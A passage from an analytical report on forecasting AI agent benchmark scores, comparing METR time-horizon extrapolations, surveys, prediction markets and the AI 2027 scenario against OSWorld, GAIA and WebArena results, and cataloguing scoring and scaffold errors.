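When all tasks have the same length, that length cancels out when two scores are compared. The log-odds rise by *β* with each doubling, or by 0.15 a month if the doubling time is four months and 0.086 a month if it is seven. The method is then the same as drawing a logit line through OSWorld's scores, except that the slope comes from elsewhere. Starting from the score of 24.5% at the end of 2024, a four-month doubling time gives a crossing in late February 2026, while the line through OSWorld's own two scores gave August 2026. A seven-month doubling time gives January 2027, which is worse than either,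 so the method improves on that line only if the forecaster chooses the right doubling time.

Working backwards from the record scores gives the horizon that each one implies.

| Date | Best OSWorld score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12.24% | 16 seconds |
| December 2024 | 24.5% | 42 seconds |
| May 2025 | 42.5% | 1.8 minutes |
| December 2025 | 72.6% | 8 minutes |
| July 2026 | 90.2% | 34 minutes |

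That is seven doublings in 27 months, or one every 3.9 months. METR's 2026 updates cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity but not computer use, so this is only a rough substitute for a proper measurement. The last value is the least certain, since a score one point lower would reduce it to 30 minutes, but it is of the same order as the 20 minutes that the formula gives for OSWorld 2.0. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that people take a median of about 1.6 hours on OSWorld 2.0 tasks and that the best agent fully completed 20.6% of them.

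### Are longer tasks harder?

The formula works only if agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR's July 2025 study found this pattern in competitive programming. The study did not find it in questions about videos, where a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question harder, or in freelance programming jobs, where METR used a job's price as a stand-in for its length.

On GAIA, scores are at least lower on the questions that take people longer. Checkers took 6.8 minutes on a Level 1 question and 17.7 minutes on a Level 3 question, and the record-setting entry of June 2026 scored 97.85% on Level 1 and 87.76% on Level 3.

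Forecasting from task length is more doubtful for computer use than for software. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts its tasks by the estimated time a skilled user would need. Among tasks of under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for them. (These percentages could come from as few as nine tasks.) Agents took more steps on longer tasks, but their success didn't follow human time as closely as it does in software. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes this to the demands of reading and operating a screen, which can make an agent fail at a task that a person finds trivial, and concludes that software trends apply only partly to computer use.

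Human time can also be a poor measure of how many steps a task takes. In *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on five operating systems, people needed an average of 89 steps and 165 seconds for a task on macOS, but 46 steps and 207 seconds on Android. People spend some of that time waiting for programs to start and respond. If an agent's risk of failure depends on the number of steps, the macOS tasks could be harder for it even though people finish them faster.

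BrowseComp fits the method worst. People gave up on about 70% of the questions after at least two hours, so nobody knows how long most of them would take a person. METR also doesn't count needle-in-a-haystack searches as long tasks, because many people, or many copies of a model, could split the work. A two-hour question may amount to a short task for an agent that runs dozens of searches at once. Deep Research could answer about half of these questions when the best agents still failed most OSWorld tasks that took a student two minutes.

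### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler explanation for METR's curves in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate is then

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

and the horizon *h* is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This resembles the ten-step question in which every step carries the same risk of a mistake, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, compared with 35% under METR's formula. It would do better on short tasks, reaching 80% at 19 minutes instead of 12, and 99% at 52 seconds instead of 18.

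For OSWorld, Ord's formula lowers the horizon needed to match the students from 8 minutes to 5.5. Starting again from a two-minute horizon in March 2025, agents would match the students in September 2025 if the horizon doubles every four months and in January 2026 if it doubles every seven. With this formula, the slower pace gives the better forecast, so we can't tell from the OSWorld result which combination of curve and doubling time is right.

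Ord has since dropped the idea that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. Another researcher, Hamilton, fitted curves in which this risk can rise or fall. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant risk, and lower values mean a falling one. Leading models came out between 0.6 and 0.9, and people at about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how Ord's view changed and why the evidence is weaker than it looks.

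Zhao proves that curves of success rate against task length can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. The risk could be constant within each task but high on some tasks and low on others. The agent would then fail early on many of the risky tasks, so more of its successes on longer tasks would come from safe ones. The average risk would seem to fall with length even though the risk within each task stayed constant. A slope of 0.6 is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within a task.

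If the risk of failure is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row on one task as to succeed once on a task four times as long. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than the usual one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Runs on the same task therefore agree more than a constant risk predicts, just as GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others.

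Zhao gives two possible reasons for this. The risk may rise as a task goes on, or human time may be only a loose guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Telling them apart would take experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths. The second would be a bigger problem for forecasters, who have little besides human times to use when converting a horizon into a benchmark score.

### Doubling times since Time Horizon 1.1

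In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024.

Some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the trend between them became steeper. METR acknowledges that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. At four months per doubling, a 55% change equals two and a half months of progress.

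At the fastest of these rates, a doubling every 89 days from March 2025, agents would have passed the students on OSWorld in early September, seven weeks before the first company claimed that they had. OSWorld's scores imply a doubling time of 3.9 months, which is between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024.

Forecasts of software horizons based on the older trend have been too low. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) compared eight later frontier models with that trend, and all eight had longer horizons than it predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. If horizons double every seven months, a factor of 3.6 puts a model about 13 months ahead of the trend. Using the more recent trend, the same study projects that agents will reach a 50% success rate on week-long tasks around December 2026.

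Nobody can check that date precisely, because METR's estimates have become much less certain as horizons have grown. Even in early 2025, the estimates depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of those lasting two to four hours. According to the post, such comparisons rest on just 14 tasks.

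By February 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. To find an upper limit, METR needs tasks that a model can't do, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

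The human times for METR's 31 longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured only 5 of them and estimated the rest. In March 2026, it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its results. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the new set of tasks nearly saturated.

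METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but were weaker at those requiring judgment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

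### Half the time or four times in five

Horizons at 50% and 80% reliability may no longer grow at the same rate, which is another reason for caution. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster doubling time, noticed that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than 50% horizons since o3. One suggested that noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a much larger gap on real work. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours, but figures from inside AI companies suggest about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing testers who come to a task without background, while someone who knows the field might finish it up to ten times faster.

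OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting both groups into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubled every five months, a little slower than on METR's own tasks.

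But the slope fell from 0.69 to 0.46 over the same months, so the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, both much longer than 16 minutes. If it is right, Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth are partly the same progress measured at different levels of reliability.

For benchmark forecasts, the higher level is often the relevant one because the human scores on OSWorld, WebArena and GAIA are between 72% and 92%. An agent with an eight-minute horizon would match the students' score on OSWorld if the slope were 0.6, but would score only 68% if it were 0.46.

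## Forecasts by surveys, markets and scenario writers

People can adjust their forecasts as soon as they hear about a new training method, whereas a formula fitted to old scores can't account for it until the first models trained with it have been scored. People can also overreact to the news. Several groups have published forecasts based on judgment for OSWorld, GAIA and similar benchmarks, and most of the forecast dates have now passed.

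### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that AI Digest, a publisher of explainers about AI, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. People forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, as well as company revenues, public opinion and the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. After filtering, 421 respondents remained. They could skip any question, and 352 answered the one about OSWorld.

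The respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter, so they were not representative of AI researchers, and even less so of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

The survey form listed the best OSWorld score at the time (24.5%) and the students' score (72.4%). The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, which would have closed about three-quarters of the gap, and the actual result was 72.6%.

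People with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as an engineering problem that more work would solve. Those with low forecasts pointed out that it requires understanding images, which language models were bad at. Epoch AI thinks this argument was overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, though few people knew this at the time.

The size of the forecast error depends on which result is used. Epoch AI's analysis first used 66.3%, the score of Claude Opus 4.5 without a scaffold, and later changed it to Agent S3's 72.6%. This raised the median forecast's error from 6 points to 13. It also moved the result from below the students' score to just above it, which made the typical respondent wrong that people would still lead.

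Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On OSWorld, 85.8% of the 127 valid ranges contained it, which suggests that people were, if anything, slightly underconfident. But the appendix to Epoch AI's analysis still refers to a result of 66.3%, so the 85.8% may be based on that figure rather than the updated 72.6%. Any range with an upper end between the two results would now count as a miss.

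The survey covered the same three benchmarks for which Pimpale and colleagues fitted curves in early 2025, so the two can be compared directly. For OSWorld, the table uses the logit line through the two 2024 scores.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Survey median | Curve | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 54% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
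| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | None | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |

The survey came closer on OSWorld and RE-Bench, and the curves came closer on Cybench and, by one point, on SWE-bench Verified. The RE-Bench comparison overstates the survey's advantage because the curve for that benchmark assumed a simple scaffold. On OSWorld, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, both methods erred in the same direction.

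Across all five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 ranges (81%) contained the result, close to the intended 80%. That is impressive, but it is based on only five outcomes, and a surprise on one benchmark makes many ranges miss together, as happened on Cybench. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges.

Part of the error in the Cybench forecast came from the survey form, which gave the best score as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had forecast the same growth in logits from 45%, their median would have been about 71% instead of 62%, which would have removed nearly half of the error. Epoch AI adds that some respondents didn't extrapolate past scores and that many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test.

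A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above the maximum possible score of about 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered this limit.

### What o3 did to the forecasts

The survey's best-looking forecast, for FrontierMath, was off by less than one point, partly through luck. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost three weeks after the survey opened, and reported that the model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%.

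The median forecast before the announcement was near 11%, about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was near 51%, about 10 points too high. About a third of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard (138 of 413) had answered before the announcement. The pooled median happened to be 40%, but it would have been too low with more early answers and too high with fewer.

The later group was right to raise its forecasts, which ended up much closer to the result. But it treated a one-off jump as a sign of how fast scores would keep rising. Its starting point of 24% was also probably too high, because that score came from OpenAI's own testing, and the best score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake in May 2025, expecting FrontierMath to end the year clearly above 50%.

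People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were about as accurate. Those with later dates scored slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

Forecasters could also rank high without good benchmark forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reports on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She registered them on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced.

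### Two forecasts for GAIA

romeodean's Metaculus question on GAIA has an even smaller error than the FrontierMath forecast. The 19 forecasters gave a community prediction of 65% for the best score before 2025, and the result was 65.12%.

That 65% was the prediction when the question closed on 31 December 2024. GAIA's leaderboard was public by then, so anyone could have done as well by copying the top score. A prediction from the week the question opened, on 24 March, would test foresight, because the best published scores were far lower then. The closing prediction mainly shows that the forecasters could look up the current top score and did not expect a last-minute record.

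Around the start of 2025, a researcher at Hugging Face made a more useful forecast. The researcher plotted agents' scores on GAIA's test set over time and concluded that agents were on course to match people in early 2026. Agents had passed the human score by mid-April 2026, possibly some months earlier, so the forecast was very good for one made more than a year ahead.

The researcher's forecast also did better than the straight line and the standard logistic curve drawn through just two scores, which predicted that agents would reach the human score in August and November 2025, respectively. The researcher's plot included more agents, which may have made the forecast less sensitive to the jump in scores at the end of 2024.

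The explanation given with the forecast fits the results less well. The researcher attributed progress mostly to better underlying models and thought that models trained specifically as agents would speed it up further. Deep Research, a model of this kind, was released within weeks. But the last twenty points came largely from systems that combined several companies' models, and scores rose more slowly than before.

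### OSWorld on Metaculus and Manifold

Several predictions of OSWorld scores survive from long before the results were known. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024 as a companion to the AI Digest survey. An early forecast on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* page, apparently from the same month, was 52.3%, but only three people had answered.

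By February 2025, ten forecasters had a median of 70.8%, with the middle half of their combined forecast between 62.3% and 80.1%. The prediction then hardly moved. It was 72.3% on 18 June and 71.9% at the last reading, with 12 forecasters. Unlike in the GAIA case, the forecast was already within two points of the result ten months ahead.

Manifold is a site where people bet on questions, mostly with play money, and the price of an answer serves as its probability. Its market *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* split the possible scores into ranges. A second version, which used a prize currency, closed early, on 12 February 2025, with odds of 24% for a score of 80–90%, 21% for 70–80%, 18% for 60–70%, and smaller chances for the other ranges.

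Spreading each probability evenly over its range gives a median of about 74%. The same odds imply a 53% chance that agents would beat the students by the end of the year. The market had only nine traders, and the result fell outside the range with the highest probability, but its median was as close to the result as Metaculus's.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Latest information used | OSWorld score | Error if the result is 72.6% | Error if it is 66.3% |
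|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, two scores from 2024 | December 2024 | 43% | −30 | −23 |
| Metaculus, 3 forecasters | December 2024 | 52% | −20 | −14 |
| Logit line, two scores from 2024 | December 2024 | 54% | −19 | −12 |
| AI Digest survey, 352 respondents | 20 January 2025 | 60% | −13 | −6 |
| Metaculus, 10 forecasters | February 2025 | 71% | −2 | +4 |
| Manifold, 9 traders | 12 February 2025 | about 74% | +1 | +7 |
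| Logit line, using Operator's score | January 2025 | 79% | +6 | +13 |

Timing is a simpler explanation than skill for why the small groups of practised forecasters did better than the large survey. On 23 January 2025, three days after the survey closed, OpenAI released Operator, an agent trained to use a web browser, with a score of 38.1% on OSWorld. Only the February forecasters could have known that the record had risen by almost 14 points in a month.

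In the last row of the table, a logit line from GPT-4's 12.24% in April 2024 to Operator's 38.1% reaches 79% at the end of 2025. It crosses the students' score in October, the month of the first claimed crossing. Replacing one data point moved the curve's forecast by 25 points. After Operator, people still forecast better than the curve, but by less than the gap between the two possible results, so it's hard to say that their judgment added much.

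Judgment helped more before Operator's release. The survey's median forecast was six points closer to the result than the logit line through the same two scores, and 17 points closer than the straight line. Respondents may have been taking into account o3 or the computer-use tools that Anthropic had released in October 2024, neither of which had yet raised the record score.

### How the markets settled on an answer

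Traders on Manifold spent much of 2025 arguing about which OSWorld scores should count. In July, XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, replaced the benchmark with OSWorld-Verified. Josh You, one of the traders, argued that the new scores should not count because they did not follow the same standard as earlier ones. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey, agreed that the answer should be based on the original benchmark "as best we can estimate", and considered cancelling the question if no estimate was possible.

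In the end, AI Digest used a score from OSWorld-Verified, and Manifold resolved its market accordingly on 17 January 2026. The last price for the winning range, 70–80%, was 83%. Agent S3's 72.6% had been public for a month, so the remaining doubt was almost certainly about the rules rather than what agents could do. If AI Digest had kept the 66.3% score, the 60–70% range, which was trading at 7%, would have won.

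The rules were meant to make the comparison with people fair, so they excluded Pass@k, in which the benchmark's own scoring program picks the best of several attempts. The students had no access to that program. Agent S3 also picks from ten attempts, but without seeing the scores. One trader argued that this was closer to a person thinking through several options before acting.

The rules also excluded any system that costs more to run than a person would charge for the same task. At $30 an hour, a person would charge about 93 cents for the students' median task of 112 seconds, which leaves about nine cents for each of Agent S3's ten attempts. The traders did not establish whether Agent S3 stayed within that limit. If it didn't, the right answer was probably 66.3%, or whatever score a cheaper scaffold had reached by then.

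### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Most of the scenario concerns events that no benchmark measures, but it includes a few precise near-term forecasts. For example, AI 2027 predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, that the leading company would have an agent scoring 80% internally in December 2025, and that the public would get a model that good in April 2026.

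These forecasts match a simple extrapolation, even though they are part of a dramatic story. The logit line through GPT-4's and Operator's scores gives 66% for the end of August 2025 and 79% for the end of December. Anyone who thought the OSWorld forecasts were extreme would have had to explain why the previous year's trend was about to slow.

Progress slowed at first. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), a mid-July post, put the best score at 45.2%, only seven points above Operator's and 20 below the forecast. It suggested that the milestones might take six months instead of three, and that if the whole scenario stretched in proportion, self-improving AI would arrive in 2029. One AI 2027 co-author mostly agreed about the direction but said that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August.

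By October the same forecast looked nearly right. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the scenario was late "by weeks, not months", citing Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of about 62% on 29 September and Agent S3's 70% with GPT-5 on 3 October. Commenters objected, and one put the delay on OSWorld at about 46%, arguing that the forecast referred to the original benchmark, where the best score was perhaps 55.6%.

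Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about eight points in the move to OSWorld-Verified, but Operator lost about seven, so the new version was not clearly easier. This weakened the objection, and the commenter withdrew the claim that progress on OSWorld was obviously slower than forecast. The commenter still argued that SWE-bench Verified, where progress was at least a third slower than forecast, was the better guide.

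The forecast for OSWorld was 65% by the end of August, 150 days after publication. Agent S3 exceeded 65% after 183 days, so progress was at least 82% as fast as forecast. If only single attempts by a model without a scaffold count, the first score above 65% was Claude Opus 4.5's 66.3% after 235 days, which is 64% of the forecast pace.

The July post's guess of six months was almost exactly right, since Agent S3's score came exactly six months after AI 2027 was published. Its inference that progress was half as fast as forecast was wrong because it measured the delay from the wrong deadline. The post also appeared during a pause in new records. CoAct-1 had a reported score of 60.76% in early August, so by the actual deadline agents were four points short of the forecast rather than 20.

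Agents met the next public milestone on time, when H Company's Holo3 scored 80.4% in the verified results of 20 April 2026, the month given in the scenario. Holo3 is a specialised model from a small company, whereas the scenario described a general-purpose agent from the market leader. In June, Anthropic claimed 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, which fits that description better. It is not publicly known whether any company had a model scoring 80% internally in December 2025.

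A commenter on the July post expected OSWorld to level off around 70% because some of its tasks depend on websites that change. The best verified score a year later was 90.2%.

### How the scenario's writers graded it

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded all its numerical forecasts for 2025 by estimating how fast each real quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, the quantities moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

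The group's figure of 58–66% depends on how it averaged the forecasts. It averaged first within categories, such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and then across them. Without the categories, the individual forecasts have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 forecasts were about computing power, which it considered less informative about the pace of progress.

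The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was among the least accurate. The scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as forecast. The writers used the same kind of reasoning for OSWorld, where scores had more room to rise, and it worked much better there.

Later in 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to 70–90%, but it also changed the calculation. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the one for OSWorld, and some old forecasts about computing power. It also replaced one estimate of how much AI speeds up research with two. Some of the increase may reflect faster progress in 2026, but the old and new figures don't measure the same things.

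The group's staff did well in the AI Digest survey, which gives a fairer comparison with other people. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Among the 138 who answered before o3, Kokotajlo came 8th. The staff gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. Their weakest forecasts were for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, which were both too high.

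### Forecasts for 2026

By 2026, OSWorld scores were high enough that people were forecasting how close to the ceiling agents would get. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covers the best OSWorld-Verified score before September 2026. Late in the forecasting period, the prediction from 143 forecasters, far more than the question's predecessor had, was 87.4%. The best verified scores by early August were 90.2% with a framework and 86.0% for a model alone, so the prediction was about three points too low or one point too high, depending on which counts. As with GAIA, a late prediction close to the current record is weak evidence of foresight.

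Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* is a worse guide. It defines saturation as 95% and gave a 49% chance of reaching it in the first half of the year, when no verified score came near that level. Only two people had traded. The only options were the four quarters of 2026, so the prices added up to 100% even though saturation might not happen that year.

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, with forecasts due by 25 January. It again covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and adds a question on how much AI speeds up developers. One of the benchmarks is OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which tests AI research ability. The odds in the Manifold market *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* imply a median just under 40%, though traders gave a 15% chance to scores below 20% and an 11% chance to scores of 70% or more. The results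 are due at the end of December.

Expert panels have paid more attention to software than to browsing or computer use. The closest question is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) and 3 among the public.

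On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Within three weeks, the horizon had already passed all three groups' forecasts for December. The groups disagreed much more about when it would double from four hours to eight. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

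Cotra also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. Within a month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than half of the doublings Cotra had forecast for the year. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the January forecasts for software were already "much too conservative". Cotra's forecasts a year earlier had been too high for almost every benchmark.

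## Errors in the scores that forecasts rest on

A forecast for OSWorld could be right or wrong depending on which agent's score counted, but even when people agree on which score to use, that score can be wrong. Tasks break or change, testers use software that limits a model's performance, answers leak onto the web, and answer keys contain mistakes. Some of these errors make agents appear to pass human scores earlier than they do, and others make them appear to pass later.

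### OSWorld's changing tasks

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release, but other groups still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. About ten people then spent roughly two months on repairs, which became OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

To keep old and new scores comparable, the team mostly changed the scoring scripts rather than the tasks. Many of the changes made the marking more lenient, so they can hardly lower a score. For example, one task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the script now accepts the result whether or not the agent also changes the blank line between them. Other scripts now ignore dollar signs in spreadsheet cells, allow small differences in color, or give partial credit for a nearly correct document.

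A few repairs instead made tasks stricter by ruling out workarounds, for example by allowing only GIMP's built-in features. The team also found that agents could do some of the supposedly impossible tasks by installing an extension or using a second program.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained points in the reruns and Operator lost them, but these results don't settle whether the new version is easier. XLANG Lab didn't have the developers' software for running these models, so it relied heavily on another project's setup and on published examples. Operator's score may have dropped because of a weaker setup rather than harder tasks.

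XLANG Lab also moved the tests to Amazon's cloud and made each setup step wait for the previous one to finish. Previously, a slow computer could cause an agent to fail before it had done anything, for example because the script that placed the cursor ran before the document had finished loading.

This affects any trend line that runs through both versions. At the end of July 2025, a forecaster could have drawn a logit line from the 24.5% scored on the old version seven months earlier to CoAct-1's 60.76% on the new one. That line reaches the students' score around 10 October. If the repairs had raised CoAct-1's score by five points, a line through old-version scores alone would reach the students' score in late November. If they had lowered it by five points, the date would be early September. So an unknown change of five points moves the forecast by five or six weeks in either direction.

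Lenient repairs also make agents appear to reach the human score earlier, because the students' scores were never adjusted for them. One remedy is to run several old agents on both versions and adjust the earlier scores by the average difference. Two agents are too few when one gains eight points and the other loses seven.

Epoch AI found that the team updated about another 10% of the instructions after July 2025, so two scores on "OSWorld-Verified" may come from different versions of the test.

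Changes to websites have the opposite effect on the crossing date. About 36 tasks use live web data, and they can become impossible even if the benchmark stays the same. The site speedtest.net removed the export button that one task required, and the car rental site Budget.com began asking visitors to prove they were human. XLANG Lab replaced some of the sites, lengthened booking periods and labeled the tasks most likely to break.

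If half of these web tasks stopped working, an agent would have to solve 76.2% of the benchmark's remaining tasks to match the students' overall score of 72.36%. At the 2025 rate of progress, that would delay agents matching the students by about five weeks.

Agents can do some OSWorld tasks partly or wholly without the graphical interface. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. Agents therefore probably matched people at using a graphical interface later than their OSWorld scores reached the human level.

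### WebArena's audits

WebArena's websites run on the tester's own machines, so they don't change unexpectedly, but its answer key and marking still had faults. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, the software company ServiceNow corrected these faults in WebArena-Verified, which also has version-controlled data and marking programs that always give the same verdict on the same result, unlike the original's GPT-4 judge.

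If a reference answer is wrong, an agent can do the task correctly and still be marked as failing, which makes agents appear to reach human-level scores later than they do. Judges that accept wrong answers have the opposite effect. Graduate students scored 78.24% on the original WebArena tasks, so an agent that scored 79% on WebArena-Verified would not clearly have outperformed them.

Some testers can't run the whole benchmark. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a new way for agents to access the web, used only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 required could not be downloaded. An agent that would score 74.3% on the full set, which was WebArena's record in early 2026, would score anywhere from 73.5% to 76.4% on the 789 tasks, depending on how many of the missing tasks it could solve. A score of 76.4% is about halfway between 74.3% and the human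 score.

*Web$hell* also dropped questions from WebWalkerQA, a test of finding evidence by following links, if their pages had disappeared or no longer supported the answer, which left 420 questions. This is fairer than counting the dropped questions as failures, but a team that repeats the test a year later may have to use a different set.

A scoring program repeats the same mistake every time, so people sometimes have to check its verdicts. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) checked them by hand for all 165 tasks in a smaller version of WebArena. It also split tasks into subgoals and checked progress after each action, which can distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never started.

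### One model, two scaffolds

Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark*, a 2025 table, lists the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results on the public questions. The best score was 64.85%, by Claude Opus 4 with high reasoning. Runs cost from $4.97 for DeepSeek V3 to $1,686.07 for Claude Opus 4 in a different scaffold. The most expensive run cost more than twice as much as the best one and scored seven points lower.

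Claude Sonnet 4.5 later raised the best score to 74.5% at a cost of $178, according to the leaderboard's main page, Princeton University's *HAL*. The same model scored 30.9% in the other scaffold and cost $452, according to Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research*. The table compares models that ran in both scaffolds with the same reasoning setting.

| Model | Princeton's generalist scaffold | Open Deep Research scaffold | Difference (points) |
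|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | 30.9% | +44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high reasoning | 68.5% | 25.5% | +43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% | 35.8% | +28 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% | 47.9% | +10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 57.6% | −27 |

Most of these figures come from a single run with a standard error of about four points, so noise could account for most of the gap for o4-mini, but not for most of any gap above 25 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the choice of scaffold made as much difference, in logits, as about 16 months of progress at the rate GAIA's official record rose from the end of 2024 to April 2026.

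Which scaffold works better depends on the model. Claude Opus 4 did far worse in the scaffold that suited Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. Testing every model in the same scaffold treats them equally, but it may understate what some of them can do, which would make agents appear to reach human-level scores later than they actually do.

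Scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, rose quickly with a change of scaffold, a newer model and corrected marking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.3% in Princeton's generalist scaffold, 37.8% in one built for the benchmark, and 62.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77.8% in Claude Code by automatic marking, and 95.5% after people corrected the marking. Princeton declared the benchmark solved. A forecaster who had extrapolated scores from the older scaffolds would have predicted a much later date.

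### Single models and the official GAIA leaderboard

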